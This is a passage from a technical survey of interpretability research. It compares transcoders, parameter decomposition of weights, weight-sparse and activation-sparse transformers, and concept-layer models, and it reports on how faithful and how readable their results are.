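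Errors in early layers also cause errors in later ones. Ameisen and colleagues trained their transcoder on activations from the original model. In the full replacement model, the second layer's input contains errors from the first layer, the third layer's input contains errors from the first two, and so on, so the transcoder has to handle inputs unlike those it trained on. In an image generator, errors can also carry over from one step to the next.

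Training the whole replacement together might help, but when Draye and colleagues tried to improve the replacement score directly, training became unstable and the results were noisy. Larger transcoders aren't a complete solution either. In the disturbance tests described earlier, local replacement models with larger transcoders predicted the size of the effects less accurately. The fixed normalisation factors may contribute to these errors.

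Keeping the original attention heads makes a replacement model more faithful, but leaves part of the computation unexplained. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to choose the year in which World War II ended from three options, and answers "B". The graph shows that a feature for text following "(b)" led to the answer, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. In further experiments, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that respond to the correct option and affect the answer, but they could only guess how the attention heads use them.

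An attention pattern depends on pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 feature pairs for every head and every pair of positions. Several heads may also perform one function together, so studying them separately could be misleading. Replacing the heads as well would probably reduce fidelity further, as it did when Hayes and colleagues replaced attention patterns with programs.

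### Features that are really neurons

Researchers turned to transcoders because individual neurons often respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski reported that many transcoder features are close copies of individual neurons. They compared the directions each feature reads and writes with those of every neuron in the same MLP layer. They called a feature a neuron feature if both directions had a cosine similarity above a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Two random directions in the 2,560-dimensional residual stream of one of their models typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

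They studied 13 public transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. These are results for Google's Gemma 3 models, measured about two-thirds of the way through the layers:

| Parameters in the model | Neuron features as a share of all features | Share of feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| 4 billion | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| 12 billion | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| 27 billion | 37.1% | 82.8% |

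Neuron features are active much more often than the others, so they account for most of the activity even when they are a small fraction of all features. The increase with model size is partly because the transcoders all had about 262,000 features, while the larger models had more neurons to copy. Neuron features were much rarer in early layers.

The remaining features seem less closely tied to the original network. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. With about a million features, only 22,000 appeared in both, and roughly half of those were neuron features. They also compared how the transcoder and the original MLP layer respond to small changes in the input. The similarity was about 0.3, almost all of it due to neuron features, and about 0.05 for the other features alone.

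They then used the neurons themselves as a replacement. On each token, they kept only the most active neurons in each layer, typically between 32 and 128, and set the rest to zero. This worked badly without adjustment. But after they trained one extra matrix per layer to correct the output, the replacement's predictions were closer to the original model's than a transcoder's were, measured by KL divergence. It still reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately than the transcoder did.

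So much of what transcoders reconstruct may have little effect on the model's predictions. However, the comparison favoured the neurons, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the extra matrices partly to reduce KL divergence and did not give the transcoders the same adjustment. The result therefore shows that a few active neurons and a simple correction can preserve a lot of the model's behaviour, but it does not show that neurons are better than transcoders.

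Transcoder features are still easier to interpret than neurons in some respects. An AI judge found neurons about as clear as transcoder features when the neurons were strongly active, but harder to interpret at lower activity. Transcoders were also much better at picking out common word pairs such as "social security". The feature that best detected a pair responded most strongly to that pair in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. It remains unclear whether the model itself uses such features or whether the transcoder introduced them.

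Cross-layer transcoders raise the same doubt. In two of them, the features that wrote most strongly to later layers were the least like neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't match the original computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* also reports early signs that the two designs can yield very different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models.

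For people trying to rebuild a model, this makes the substitution less useful. A transcoder takes a lot of compute to train and lowers fidelity, and much of its useful activity may copy parts already in the model. The case for transcoders is weakest for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons on each token and include most leading open-weight models. These models have so many neurons that Shabalin and Piotrowski in practice advise against using transcoders on them. Starting from the original neurons avoids some of these problems, but people still have to make sense of neurons with several meanings. Parameter decomposition also starts from the original weights, but it doesn't assume that single neurons are the right pieces.

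## Can a model's own weights be divided into understandable parts?

In 2026, researchers divided the attention and MLP weights of a small language model into about 10,000 simple pieces, many with a recognisable function. But when they ran the model using only the pieces that seemed to matter for each token, it predicted text about as well as the full model had 12% of the way through training. The method has so far worked badly on larger models.

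### The argument for working on weights

A transcoder has a different mathematical form from the MLP layer it replaces, so it can produce the same activations by different steps, as Olah's absolute-value example showed. A post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, raises the related problem that a method that studies activations in isolation may find patterns that come from the data and play no part in the model's own computation.

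One reader of the post gave an example in which the activations at some point in a model lie along a complicated curve, and the next layer rotates the whole space. The layer applies the same rotation to every point, whether or not it is on the curve. A transcoder trained on the layer's inputs and outputs would still learn separate features for different parts of the curve.

The layer's weights contain only the rotation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the weights themselves into pieces. The pieces add up to the original weights and work with the original non-linear functions, so any combination of them is a network of the same form as the original.

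Researchers who work on activations have several replies. Olah thinks a transcoder can diverge only so far from the original computation, because it has to match the original after every layer. Two sorting programs whose memory matched after every step would probably be using the same algorithm. He also points out that different weights can describe the same computation. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged.

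Commenters on the Apollo post argued that knowing which concepts a model represents is already useful. If a model stores "red" and "square" separately and a sparse autoencoder finds "red square", people still learn something about the model's concepts. Another commenter noted that someone who knew every weight of a classifier that separates A from B couldn't judge its safety without knowing what A and B are. The Apollo researchers replied that the raw neuron activations also contain all the information, and that the difficulty is dividing it up as the model does. They agreed that their argument was not decisive.

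The case for dividing up weights is stronger for people who want to run the parts, because those parts have to keep working on new inputs. But researchers who divide up weights still work out what each part does by looking at the text on which it matters.

### How parameter decomposition works

A weight matrix *W* turns a vector *x* into another vector, *Wx*. Parameter decomposition writes the matrix as a sum:

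*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + *R*

Each product *uv*ᵀ is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind. It multiplies each entry of *x* by the matching entry of *v*, adds the results to get a single number, and outputs *u* multiplied by that number. It therefore reads one direction and writes one direction. *R* is whatever the pieces don't account for.

There are infinitely many ways to write a weight matrix as a sum of pieces. The sum can have more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Training favors sums in which few pieces matter on any one input.

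To decide which pieces matter, a second network reads the original model's activations and gives every piece a score, *g*, for each token. A score of 1 means that the piece has to stay on. A score of 0 means that people should be able to switch it off, fully or partly, without changing the model's output. During training, each piece is multiplied by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*,

where *r* is a number between 0 and 1. If *g* is 1, the piece stays fully on whatever *r* is. If *g* is 0, *r* can set it anywhere from off to fully on.

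Training adjusts the pieces and the scoring network together, and penalises five things:

- changes in the model's output, measured by KL divergence, when *r* is random
- changes in the output when an adversary chooses *r* to do as much damage as possible
- high scores, so that few pieces matter on each token
- pieces that matter on many tokens, which discourages one piece from doing two unrelated jobs
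- a large remainder, *R*, which always has a score of 0 and so should make no difference.

### Two pieces that cancel out

A small example shows why the first two penalties involve so many combinations. Suppose a matrix doubles the first entry of a vector and leaves the second as it is, so the input (1, 0) gives (2, 0). Someone proposes four pieces:

| Piece | What it does | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
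| A | Adds 2 × the first entry to the first output | (2, 0) |
| B | Adds the second entry to the second output | (0, 0) |
| C | Adds 3 × the first entry to the second output | (0, 3) |
| D | Subtracts 3 × the first entry from the second output | (0, −3) |

The pieces add up to the original matrix because C and D cancel. On this input, A alone gives the right answer, so a test that switched off B, C and D together would class all three as unimportant. That is correct for B but wrong for C and D, because switching off only C changes the output to (2, −3), and switching off only D changes it to (2, 3).

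When every combination is tested, C and D can pass only if both get a score of 1 whenever the first entry isn't zero. The penalty on high scores then favors eliminating them during training.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which someone invents one piece for each training text. Each piece produces the right output for its own text, and one extra piece makes them all add up to the original weights. The result is only a lookup table. It would pass a test that always switched off every piece except the one for the current text, but it fails when some of the others stay on.

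The stricter test also matters for combining explanations. If one set of pieces explains the model's behaviour on one text and a second set explains its behaviour on another, a model with both sets switched on should handle both texts. Otherwise, people couldn't build an account of the whole network from explanations of single inputs.

### From attributions to adversaries

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) presented the first method in this line, which used attributions, or estimates of how much each part influences the output. Each component was a full-sized set of weights for the whole network, so 100 components took as much memory as 100 copies of the model. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) tried another approach on toy models. In one, it found ten subnetworks that each corresponded strongly to one input feature, as expected.

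*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computing resources needed by switching to rank-one pieces, each belonging to a single matrix. It tested them with random ablations because there are too many combinations to try. Even 1,000 unimportant pieces can be switched on or off in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, and partial settings add more.

But random tests can miss the worst combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues found that a decomposition trained only on random ablations did much worse when they searched for harmful ones. They therefore added the adversary, which uses gradient ascent to adjust the settings step by step towards a larger error. They also added the penalty on pieces that matter too often.

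### A language model in 38,912 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues, several of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire, applied this adversarial method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use after training. An average of 205 pieces mattered for each token. They did not split the table that converts between tokens and vectors, which holds more than half of the model's parameters.

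They then measured the loss with different pieces switched on, always leaving out the remainder:

| Pieces switched on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All pieces, with unimportant ones turned down by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with a score above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| All pieces, each multiplied by its score | 2.99 | 9.4% |
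| Only pieces with a score above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 82% figure mainly shows that the pieces add up to nearly the original weights. Cutting each matrix into its separate columns would score 100% on this test and explain nothing. The 11.8% figure matters most for reconstruction, because the claim that about 205 pieces account for the model's behaviour on each token depends on it. Keeping all the pieces on gives the 82% score, but then someone would have to understand how thousands of pieces interact on every token.

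The low figure is partly due to a stricter test. Bushnaq and colleagues say they could easily have reached almost perfect scores with only the important pieces switched on by training for that case directly. They didn't because the pieces could then have cheated, as C and D do in the example above.

They compare their results with the 10% that Gao and colleagues got for GPT-4 after replacing activations at a single layer. The comparison is encouraging because the new method covers every layer, but the models differ enormously in size. The score also depends on how long each model trained. In this case, a 0.01 rise in loss lowered it from 100% to 82%.

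None of these versions with pieces switched off can replace the original model on its own, because the scoring network uses the original model's activations to select the pieces. Based on its published dimensions, the scoring network has about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the model it describes, and nobody has explained how it works. It also takes later tokens in the passage as input, which a system writing new text would not have.

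### What the pieces do

Many pieces matter when the model processes recognisable kinds of text. In the second layer's attention weights, for example, one piece responds to the word "it" and another to forms of the verb "to be".

The method also makes progress on explaining attention, which the replacement models described earlier did not explain. Like many language models, this one has a head that mostly attends to the previous token, but other heads in the same layer also attend to it to some extent. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query piece and one key piece that stretch across several heads. Ablating the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating others had little effect.

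In another test, the model gave a closing angle bracket a probability of 55%. Ablating one MLP piece lowered this to 16%, ablating another lowered it to 24%, and ablating both lowered it to 5%. The researchers drew a simplified graph of 14 pieces to show how information about the opening bracket reaches the output, but the full graph is much more complex.

Such graphs show how strongly one piece influences another but not the exact calculation, so nobody could work out the model's output from the graph alone. To rebuild the computation, people would also have to understand how pieces combine when they pass through the same neurons, which Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study.

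### Stronger adversaries

A good decomposition should survive attempts to break it by changing only the pieces labelled unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues let an adversary search for one harmful group of settings to use across a batch of 128 passages:

| Steps in the adversary's search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

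Assigning equal probability to each of the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the adversary had therefore made the model far worse than random guessing by changing only what was supposed not to matter.

Requiring complete resistance to an adversary may be too strict. Suppose that, of 1,000 inactive pieces, half add 0.01 to some value and half subtract 0.01. Together they cancel out, but an adversary that switches off only the negative half adds 5. Few people would choose such a combination when editing a model. If the adversary must use the same settings to do damage across many passages, this becomes harder but is still possible.

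Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much resistance is enough, but they think their method should be substantially more resistant than it is now. Until it is, people can't safely assume that explanations of separate inputs will combine into a correct account of the model.

### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced all four MLP layers with transcoders. At the same sparsity, their own pieces raised the loss less than the transcoders did, under each of three ways of counting active parts. But they had trained their pieces to preserve the model's final output, whereas standard transcoders are trained to match each layer's activations.

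The advantage disappeared when they trained the transcoders on the final output too. They did this in three ways. They trained some transcoders one at a time, with the rest of the model unchanged. They trained others together, giving each either the original model's activations or activations that already contained errors from earlier transcoders, as in a working replacement. These are the increases in loss for the transcoders trained together, with a separate set of features for each layer:

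| Test | Best transcoders trained for this test | Transcoders trained for the other test | Weight pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations at every layer | 0.18 | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32–0.42 |
| Errors carry over between layers | 0.32 | 2.9–3.5 | 0.32–0.42 |

The second test is closer to running a rebuilt system, and there the best transcoders at least matched the weight pieces. But these transcoders did well only in the conditions they had trained for. They had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of imitating the original layers. Transcoders trained one at a time coped better with a change of conditions, but still raised the loss by 0.56 to 0.99 when the researchers used all four at once. The weight pieces were the most stable, which is some evidence that they follow the original computation more closely. (Oddly, their increase here is larger than the 0.23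 reported for the whole model, so these figures are best used only to compare the methods.)

The evidence is mixed on whether the pieces are the network's natural parts. When the researchers varied the number of pieces available from half to four times the original number, the method still used about 6,500 to 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all the features available to them. But repeating the training from different random starting points produced rather different pieces. The directions that the pieces read and write had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 with their closest matches in another run, compared with 0.81 for standard single-layer transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. That would be less of a problem for people who want to rebuild a network, since they need only one decomposition that works.

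### Editing a piece by hand

If people understand a part, they should be able to change it and predict the result. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". They couldn't make "o" follow every colon, because most colons aren't part of emoticons.

Researchers found six pieces in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. In one of them, they kept the direction it reads and replaced the direction it writes with one that raises the score of the token "o". The edited model gave "o" a much higher probability after the start of an emoticon, though the edit had some side effects on other text.

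For comparison, the researchers trained LoRA adapters, which are small adjustments to the same matrix, to do the same job. An adapter trained on 947 examples beat the manual edit, with fewer side effects near emoticons and in other text. One trained on only ten examples did better than the manual edit near emoticons but worse in other text. The adapters also benefited from the decomposition, because the researchers had used the chosen piece to find the training examples.

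This is a small step towards rebuilding. The researchers understood what one piece responds to well enough to give it a new output, which they could not have done with an unexplained matrix. But they left the rest of the network as it was, and did not have to explain how the network recognises an emoticon. They say they picked this task because only a few pieces seemed to handle it. The handmade curve detectors described earlier were a harder test, since people had to supply the whole circuit.

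### Larger models

In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai tested the adversarial method on one matrix from each of three larger models (*Weights Read and Write Features*). They showed an AI judge five passages, four that activated the same piece and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. They also tested whether deleting the pieces that most affected a chosen feature changed that feature more precisely than deleting random pieces did.

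| Model | Judge's accuracy, adversarial method | Judge's accuracy, new method | Precision of edits relative to random, adversarial method | Precision of edits relative to random, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% | 0.9 | 6.7 |

On the two largest models, the adversarial method's pieces were about as hard to interpret as random groups of passages, and deleting them was no more precise than deleting pieces at random. Better tuning might help. Cao and colleagues used the same main penalties for all three models, but Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the method usually needs several settings adjusted for each new model.

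Their own method reintroduces activations by training a sparse autoencoder alongside the weight pieces. Each piece switches on only when its matching feature is active. The pieces are trained to reproduce the output of their own matrix, which is an easier target than the output of the whole model. Edits still mostly changed features other than the intended one. Even on Qwen-3-8B, only about 5% of the total change was in the intended feature.

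Cao and colleagues also show that a transcoder trained on a single matrix can count as a form of parameter decomposition, so the two approaches are less separate than the original argument suggested. But their method doesn't require the pieces to add up to the original weights or to survive ablation in any combination, and these requirements are the main safeguards against pieces that match the original's output but compute it by different steps.

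These safeguards may be hard to keep. When Cao and colleagues added random ablations to the training of their transcoder version, the judge's accuracy on Qwen-3-8B fell from 60% to 22%. They still think the requirement is valuable, but they don't know whether pieces that meet it can be found.

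## Can a capable model be trained so that its circuits are readable?

Researchers have trained small language models in which people can trace some circuits down to individual weights, but nobody has done this with a capable model. The small models already need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. One company has trained a much larger model to be readable, but only the last step of its computation is easier to follow.

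Transcoders and parameter decomposition start from a trained network, so it is often unclear whether the parts they find are the network's own. Training a readable model avoids this problem, because its parts are its neurons and weights. The Transformer Programs described earlier take this idea furthest by allowing only components that translate into code. Weight-sparse training is less restrictive, since it uses an almost ordinary transformer and only limits the number of connections.

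### Training with almost every weight at zero

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained at OpenAI to predict Python code. After each training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later step makes it large enough. Training starts with all the weights in use, and the number kept usually falls gradually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

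In an ordinary transformer, every neuron can read from every channel (entry) of the residual stream vector, so training can spread a concept over hundreds of channels. When each neuron has only a few connections, spreading a concept out uses too many of them, so training tends to store it in one or two places.

When the model's size was fixed, reducing the number of nonzero weights made its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made its circuits simpler and its predictions better.

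Gao and colleagues kept one dense part, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token according to the current token. The table is easy to understand, and with it, the sparse weights don't need to store common pairs of tokens.

### Circuits for 20 tasks

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, in each of which the model chooses between two ways to continue some code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

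For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They describe this circuit as nodes joined by edges. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A pruning algorithm learns which nodes to keep by penalising both task errors and the number of nodes kept, and it freezes the rest at their average values over the training data. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

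The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. When the researchers ablated only the circuit for a task, performance on that task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

### How a model closes a quotation

The circuit for closing a string has just 12 nodes and 9 edges. Suppose the code so far is `print("hello`, in which the model treats `("` as one token. The circuit works like this:

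1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another shows the type, with a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the detector as its key. Its query at the last position is always positive, so it attends to the opening mark and ignores the tokens in between.
3. The head uses the type as its value, and copies it to the last position.
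4. A positive value raises the score of `")` and a negative value raises the score of `')`.

This account fully explains how the circuit does the task, including the attention step that most replacement models leave unexplained. But it doesn't fully describe the parts involved, because the two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network and the circuit uses only nine of them. When the researchers checked the nodes on ordinary code, some had exactly the same meaning as in the task, but others did not.

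### Predicting a mistake from a circuit

Another task is to close a list with `]` if it is flat or `]]` if it is nested. The circuit estimates the nesting depth from an average instead of counting brackets directly. One attention head attends about equally to every token so far and averages an "open bracket" signal. A second head raises the score of `]]` if this average is above a threshold.

An average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. These invented numbers show what could go wrong with a threshold of 0.15:

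| Text | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]` (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both mistakes from the circuit, and the full model made them. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. These models may calculate the same kind of average, but other methods could also fail on long lists.

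The researchers found a fault by understanding the mechanism instead of happening to test the right input, which is the sort of benefit people want from a rebuilt system. But the simplified circuit leaves out some parts of the model that also contribute, including 48 neurons in a later layer. A third circuit, which tracks the type of a variable, was harder to separate from the rest of the network.

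The researchers chose these three tasks because their circuits looked simple, and each still took a researcher about a day. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained.

### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

A pruned circuit can do a task differently from the model it came from. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. Drori also found several signs that the circuits were misleading.

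In one test, the circuit had to learn a nonsense rule: after a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods", predict "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible task of predicting "he" or "she". The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so pruning must have created the behaviour by switching off particular nodes.

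In a circuit for the sensible version, the attention head attended equally to every token, although it attended strongly to the name in the full model. The circuit still worked because the information the head moved was close to zero everywhere except at the name. Some nodes also changed meaning. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the circuit.

Such differences can cause errors on new inputs. In sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun should match the gender of the first name. Drori pruned a model using only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starting points, 77 reached the target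 loss, but many of the resulting circuits used the wrong rule and failed on the same-gender sentences.

Drori's results don't show that Gao and colleagues' circuits are wrong. Drori set pruned nodes to zero instead of to their average values, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Using averages would have required about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. And the criticism applies to the pruning method, not to sparse training itself.

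Gao and colleagues accept that their circuits would fail a stricter test, in which supposedly irrelevant nodes take values from other inputs instead of being fixed at an average. A commenter on Drori's post suggested letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to switch back on, as in the latest version of parameter decomposition.

### Describing one weight at a time

Circuits explain a model one task at a time. A full account would have to cover every weight on every kind of text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how many individual weights have a simple description of when they matter. Their method takes one nonzero weight from an MLP layer and works in four steps:

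1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in a body of text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show these places to a language model, which writes 100 short Python functions. Each function tries to predict from the nearby tokens whether the weight matters at a given position.
3. Test each function by switching the weight on only where the function says it matters. This should restore at least 75% of the weight's effect on the loss. Switching it on everywhere else should restore no more than 25%. A function that selects more than half of all positions is too broad to count.
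4. Test the best function again on ten new samples of text.

For example, one weight in the OpenAI model matters at the words "import" and "from". Switching the weight on only where a function detected these words restored 100% of its effect, while switching it on everywhere else restored none.

The results below are shares of the nonzero weights tested. The last column counts only descriptions that held up reliably across the ten new samples.

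| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new sample | Held up reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model (varied text) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they learned from the same stories, whereas Python may simply be easier to describe than English. (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe Drori's sparse model as a sparse core joined to a dense output head. Drori's post describes weight-sparse models trained alongside a separate dense model.)

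Weights with a large effect were easier to describe. In the sparse models, about a quarter of them had a reliable description. Some failures may come from the method, since its functions mostly check one or two nearby tokens and can't easily express ideas such as "inside an open string".

Even so, at least 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable description. The descriptions also cover when a weight matters but not what it does, so a person could not use them to write a replacement for it.

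Individual weights can also show distinctions that a label for the whole neuron would miss. One neuron in the OpenAI model appears to detect numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and the method gave them separate descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

### Bridges to an existing model

A readable model would be more useful if it could stand in for a model that people already use. Gao and colleagues tried to do this by training a sparse model together with bridges, which convert between its activations and those of an existing dense model. Each attention and MLP layer has a bridge before it, made up of an encoder that turns dense activations into sparse ones and a decoder that does the reverse.

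The researchers trained the bridges to convert activations accurately. They also ran hybrids that start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. A hybrid's predictions should match the dense model's. If they match wherever the crossing is, each sparse layer should be doing roughly the same job as the dense layer beside it. Ideally the researchers would train on every mixture of sparse and dense layers, but the number of mixtures doubles with each added layer, so they used only hybrids with a single crossing.

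They tested bridges on a four-layer dense model by making two edits. In the sparse model, they found a channel that represents the type of quotation mark and changed its value from double to single. They used the bridge to convert this into a change in the dense model's activations, and the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The other edit was meant to make the model treat a line ending in `return True` as if it ended in `while True`, which needs a colon. It also worked, but the effect was weaker.

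These results are preliminary. They show that the two models represent a couple of concepts in related ways, but not that the sparse model could replace the dense one. Like a transcoder, a bridged model could also match the original's activations while computing them through different steps.

### Why sparse models cost so much

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second this way, compared with about 60 trillion on its more flexible circuits. A sparse model has few nonzero weights, and they are scattered irregularly, so the chip either wastes most of its work multiplying by zero or has to use the slower circuits.

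Better software would help, and Gao and colleagues see a lot of room to improve training too. For example, many neurons currently end up unused. But they think part of the disadvantage is unavoidable. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra space for wiring to bring scattered weights to the right place, so it could never be as efficient as a chip for dense models.

They also struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They conclude that the method will probably never produce a frontier model, and that using it to explain all of an existing one would be infeasible. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao writes that having to pretrain a special model is a downside, but one the team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

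The team hopes to use sparse models for research. One plan is to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3 (2020) and look for patterns that also occur in stronger models. Another is to train a bridged model on one important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, which would cost much less than covering everything a frontier model does.

### Limiting active neurons instead of weights

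Another option, which takes less compute, is to leave the weights dense and allow only a few neurons to be active at once. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trains a five-layer model this way on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active can contribute at each token. A transcoder works the same way, but here the sparse layer is part of the model from the start, so it doesn't have to approximate an existing layer.

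The researchers measured how readable the neurons were by having a language model describe each one and then use the description to predict which new passages would activate it. The predictions were 86.6% accurate, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. For 14 of 15 prompts, a circuit of 50 neurons or fewer gave the predicted word at least 95% of its original probability. The median circuit size was 12 neurons. These circuits are less complete than the weight-sparse ones because they include only MLP neurons and leave the attention heads as they were.

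The model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model with the same loss. That is a much smaller penalty than for weight-sparse models, though the two figures measure different things. Across 35 models of different widths, cutting active neurons from 64 to 8 required only about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same. Nobody has yet shown that this holds for a large model trained on varied text.

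Korznikov and colleagues also used the model to test transcoders, since they knew which neurons a transcoder should find. They gave the transcoder the correct number of features and the correct number of active ones. Even then, the cosine similarity between the directions that the neurons write and the closest transcoder features averaged only 0.71. This strengthens the case for making a model readable during training instead of trying to recover its parts later.

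### An 8-billion-parameter model with a concept layer

In *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs announced a much larger model, which it calls the first inherently interpretable language model. The model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It generates text by filling in blanks within blocks of 64 tokens, instead of always writing the next token.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain how it works. Just before the output, a concept layer splits the model's final vector, *h*, into three parts:

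*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

The vector *k* is a weighted sum of known concepts. An AI system extracted more than 33,000 of these concepts from documents and used them to label the training text. The vector *u* is a weighted sum of unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. The remainder is *ε*. The output step is linear, so each possible token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts. For example, a score of 8 might consist of 3 from known concepts, 4 from unknown ones and 1 from the remainder.

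As with the error terms in local replacement models, this exactness is no evidence that the concepts are accurate. A better measure is the share of the score that comes from concepts, ignoring plus and minus signs. In the example it is 7 out of 8, or 87.5%. Steerling-8B's average was 87.6% before it was trained to follow instructions, but this includes unknown concepts, which nobody has named. Removing the remainder would have raised the share to 100%, but in smaller tests this harmed the model's abilities too much.

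A bigger limitation is that everything before the concept layer is a transformer with no such constraints. The layer shows which concepts contribute to a token but not how the model arrived at them. If the model solved an equation, people might see that "algebra" contributed to the answer but none of the steps. So Steerling-8B's final step is partly readable, but its circuits are no easier to read than those of other models.

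People can also try to change the output by strengthening a concept. An AI judge rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and for its quality, and the combined score was 1.15. Describing the concept in the prompt scored 1.16 with an earlier version of the model, so the concept layer gave no clear advantage over prompting.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, all from 2025 or earlier, scored between 48.2% and 67.3%, but had used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The concept layer makes up only about 4% of the parameters, and experiments with smaller models suggest that its overhead does not grow with scale. The overhead is small largely because the layer leaves most of the model's computation unchanged.

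## Can AI systems write the explanations, and can the explanations stand in for the parts?

AI systems can describe millions of features, but so far the descriptions are too imprecise to replace the features. In the most direct test, researchers replaced the feature detectors in one layer of a small language model with written descriptions. The model then predicted text about as badly as if they had deleted the layer.

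Networks have too many features for people to explain by hand, so the work has to be automated. OpenAI's researchers needed about a day for each of the simplest circuits in their weight-sparse models. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that Anthropic's circuit graphs take a few hours per prompt, even when the prompt has only tens of words. The autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained for GPT-4 has 16 million features. A person who labeled one every five minutes for 2,000 hours a year would need about 670 years to label them all.

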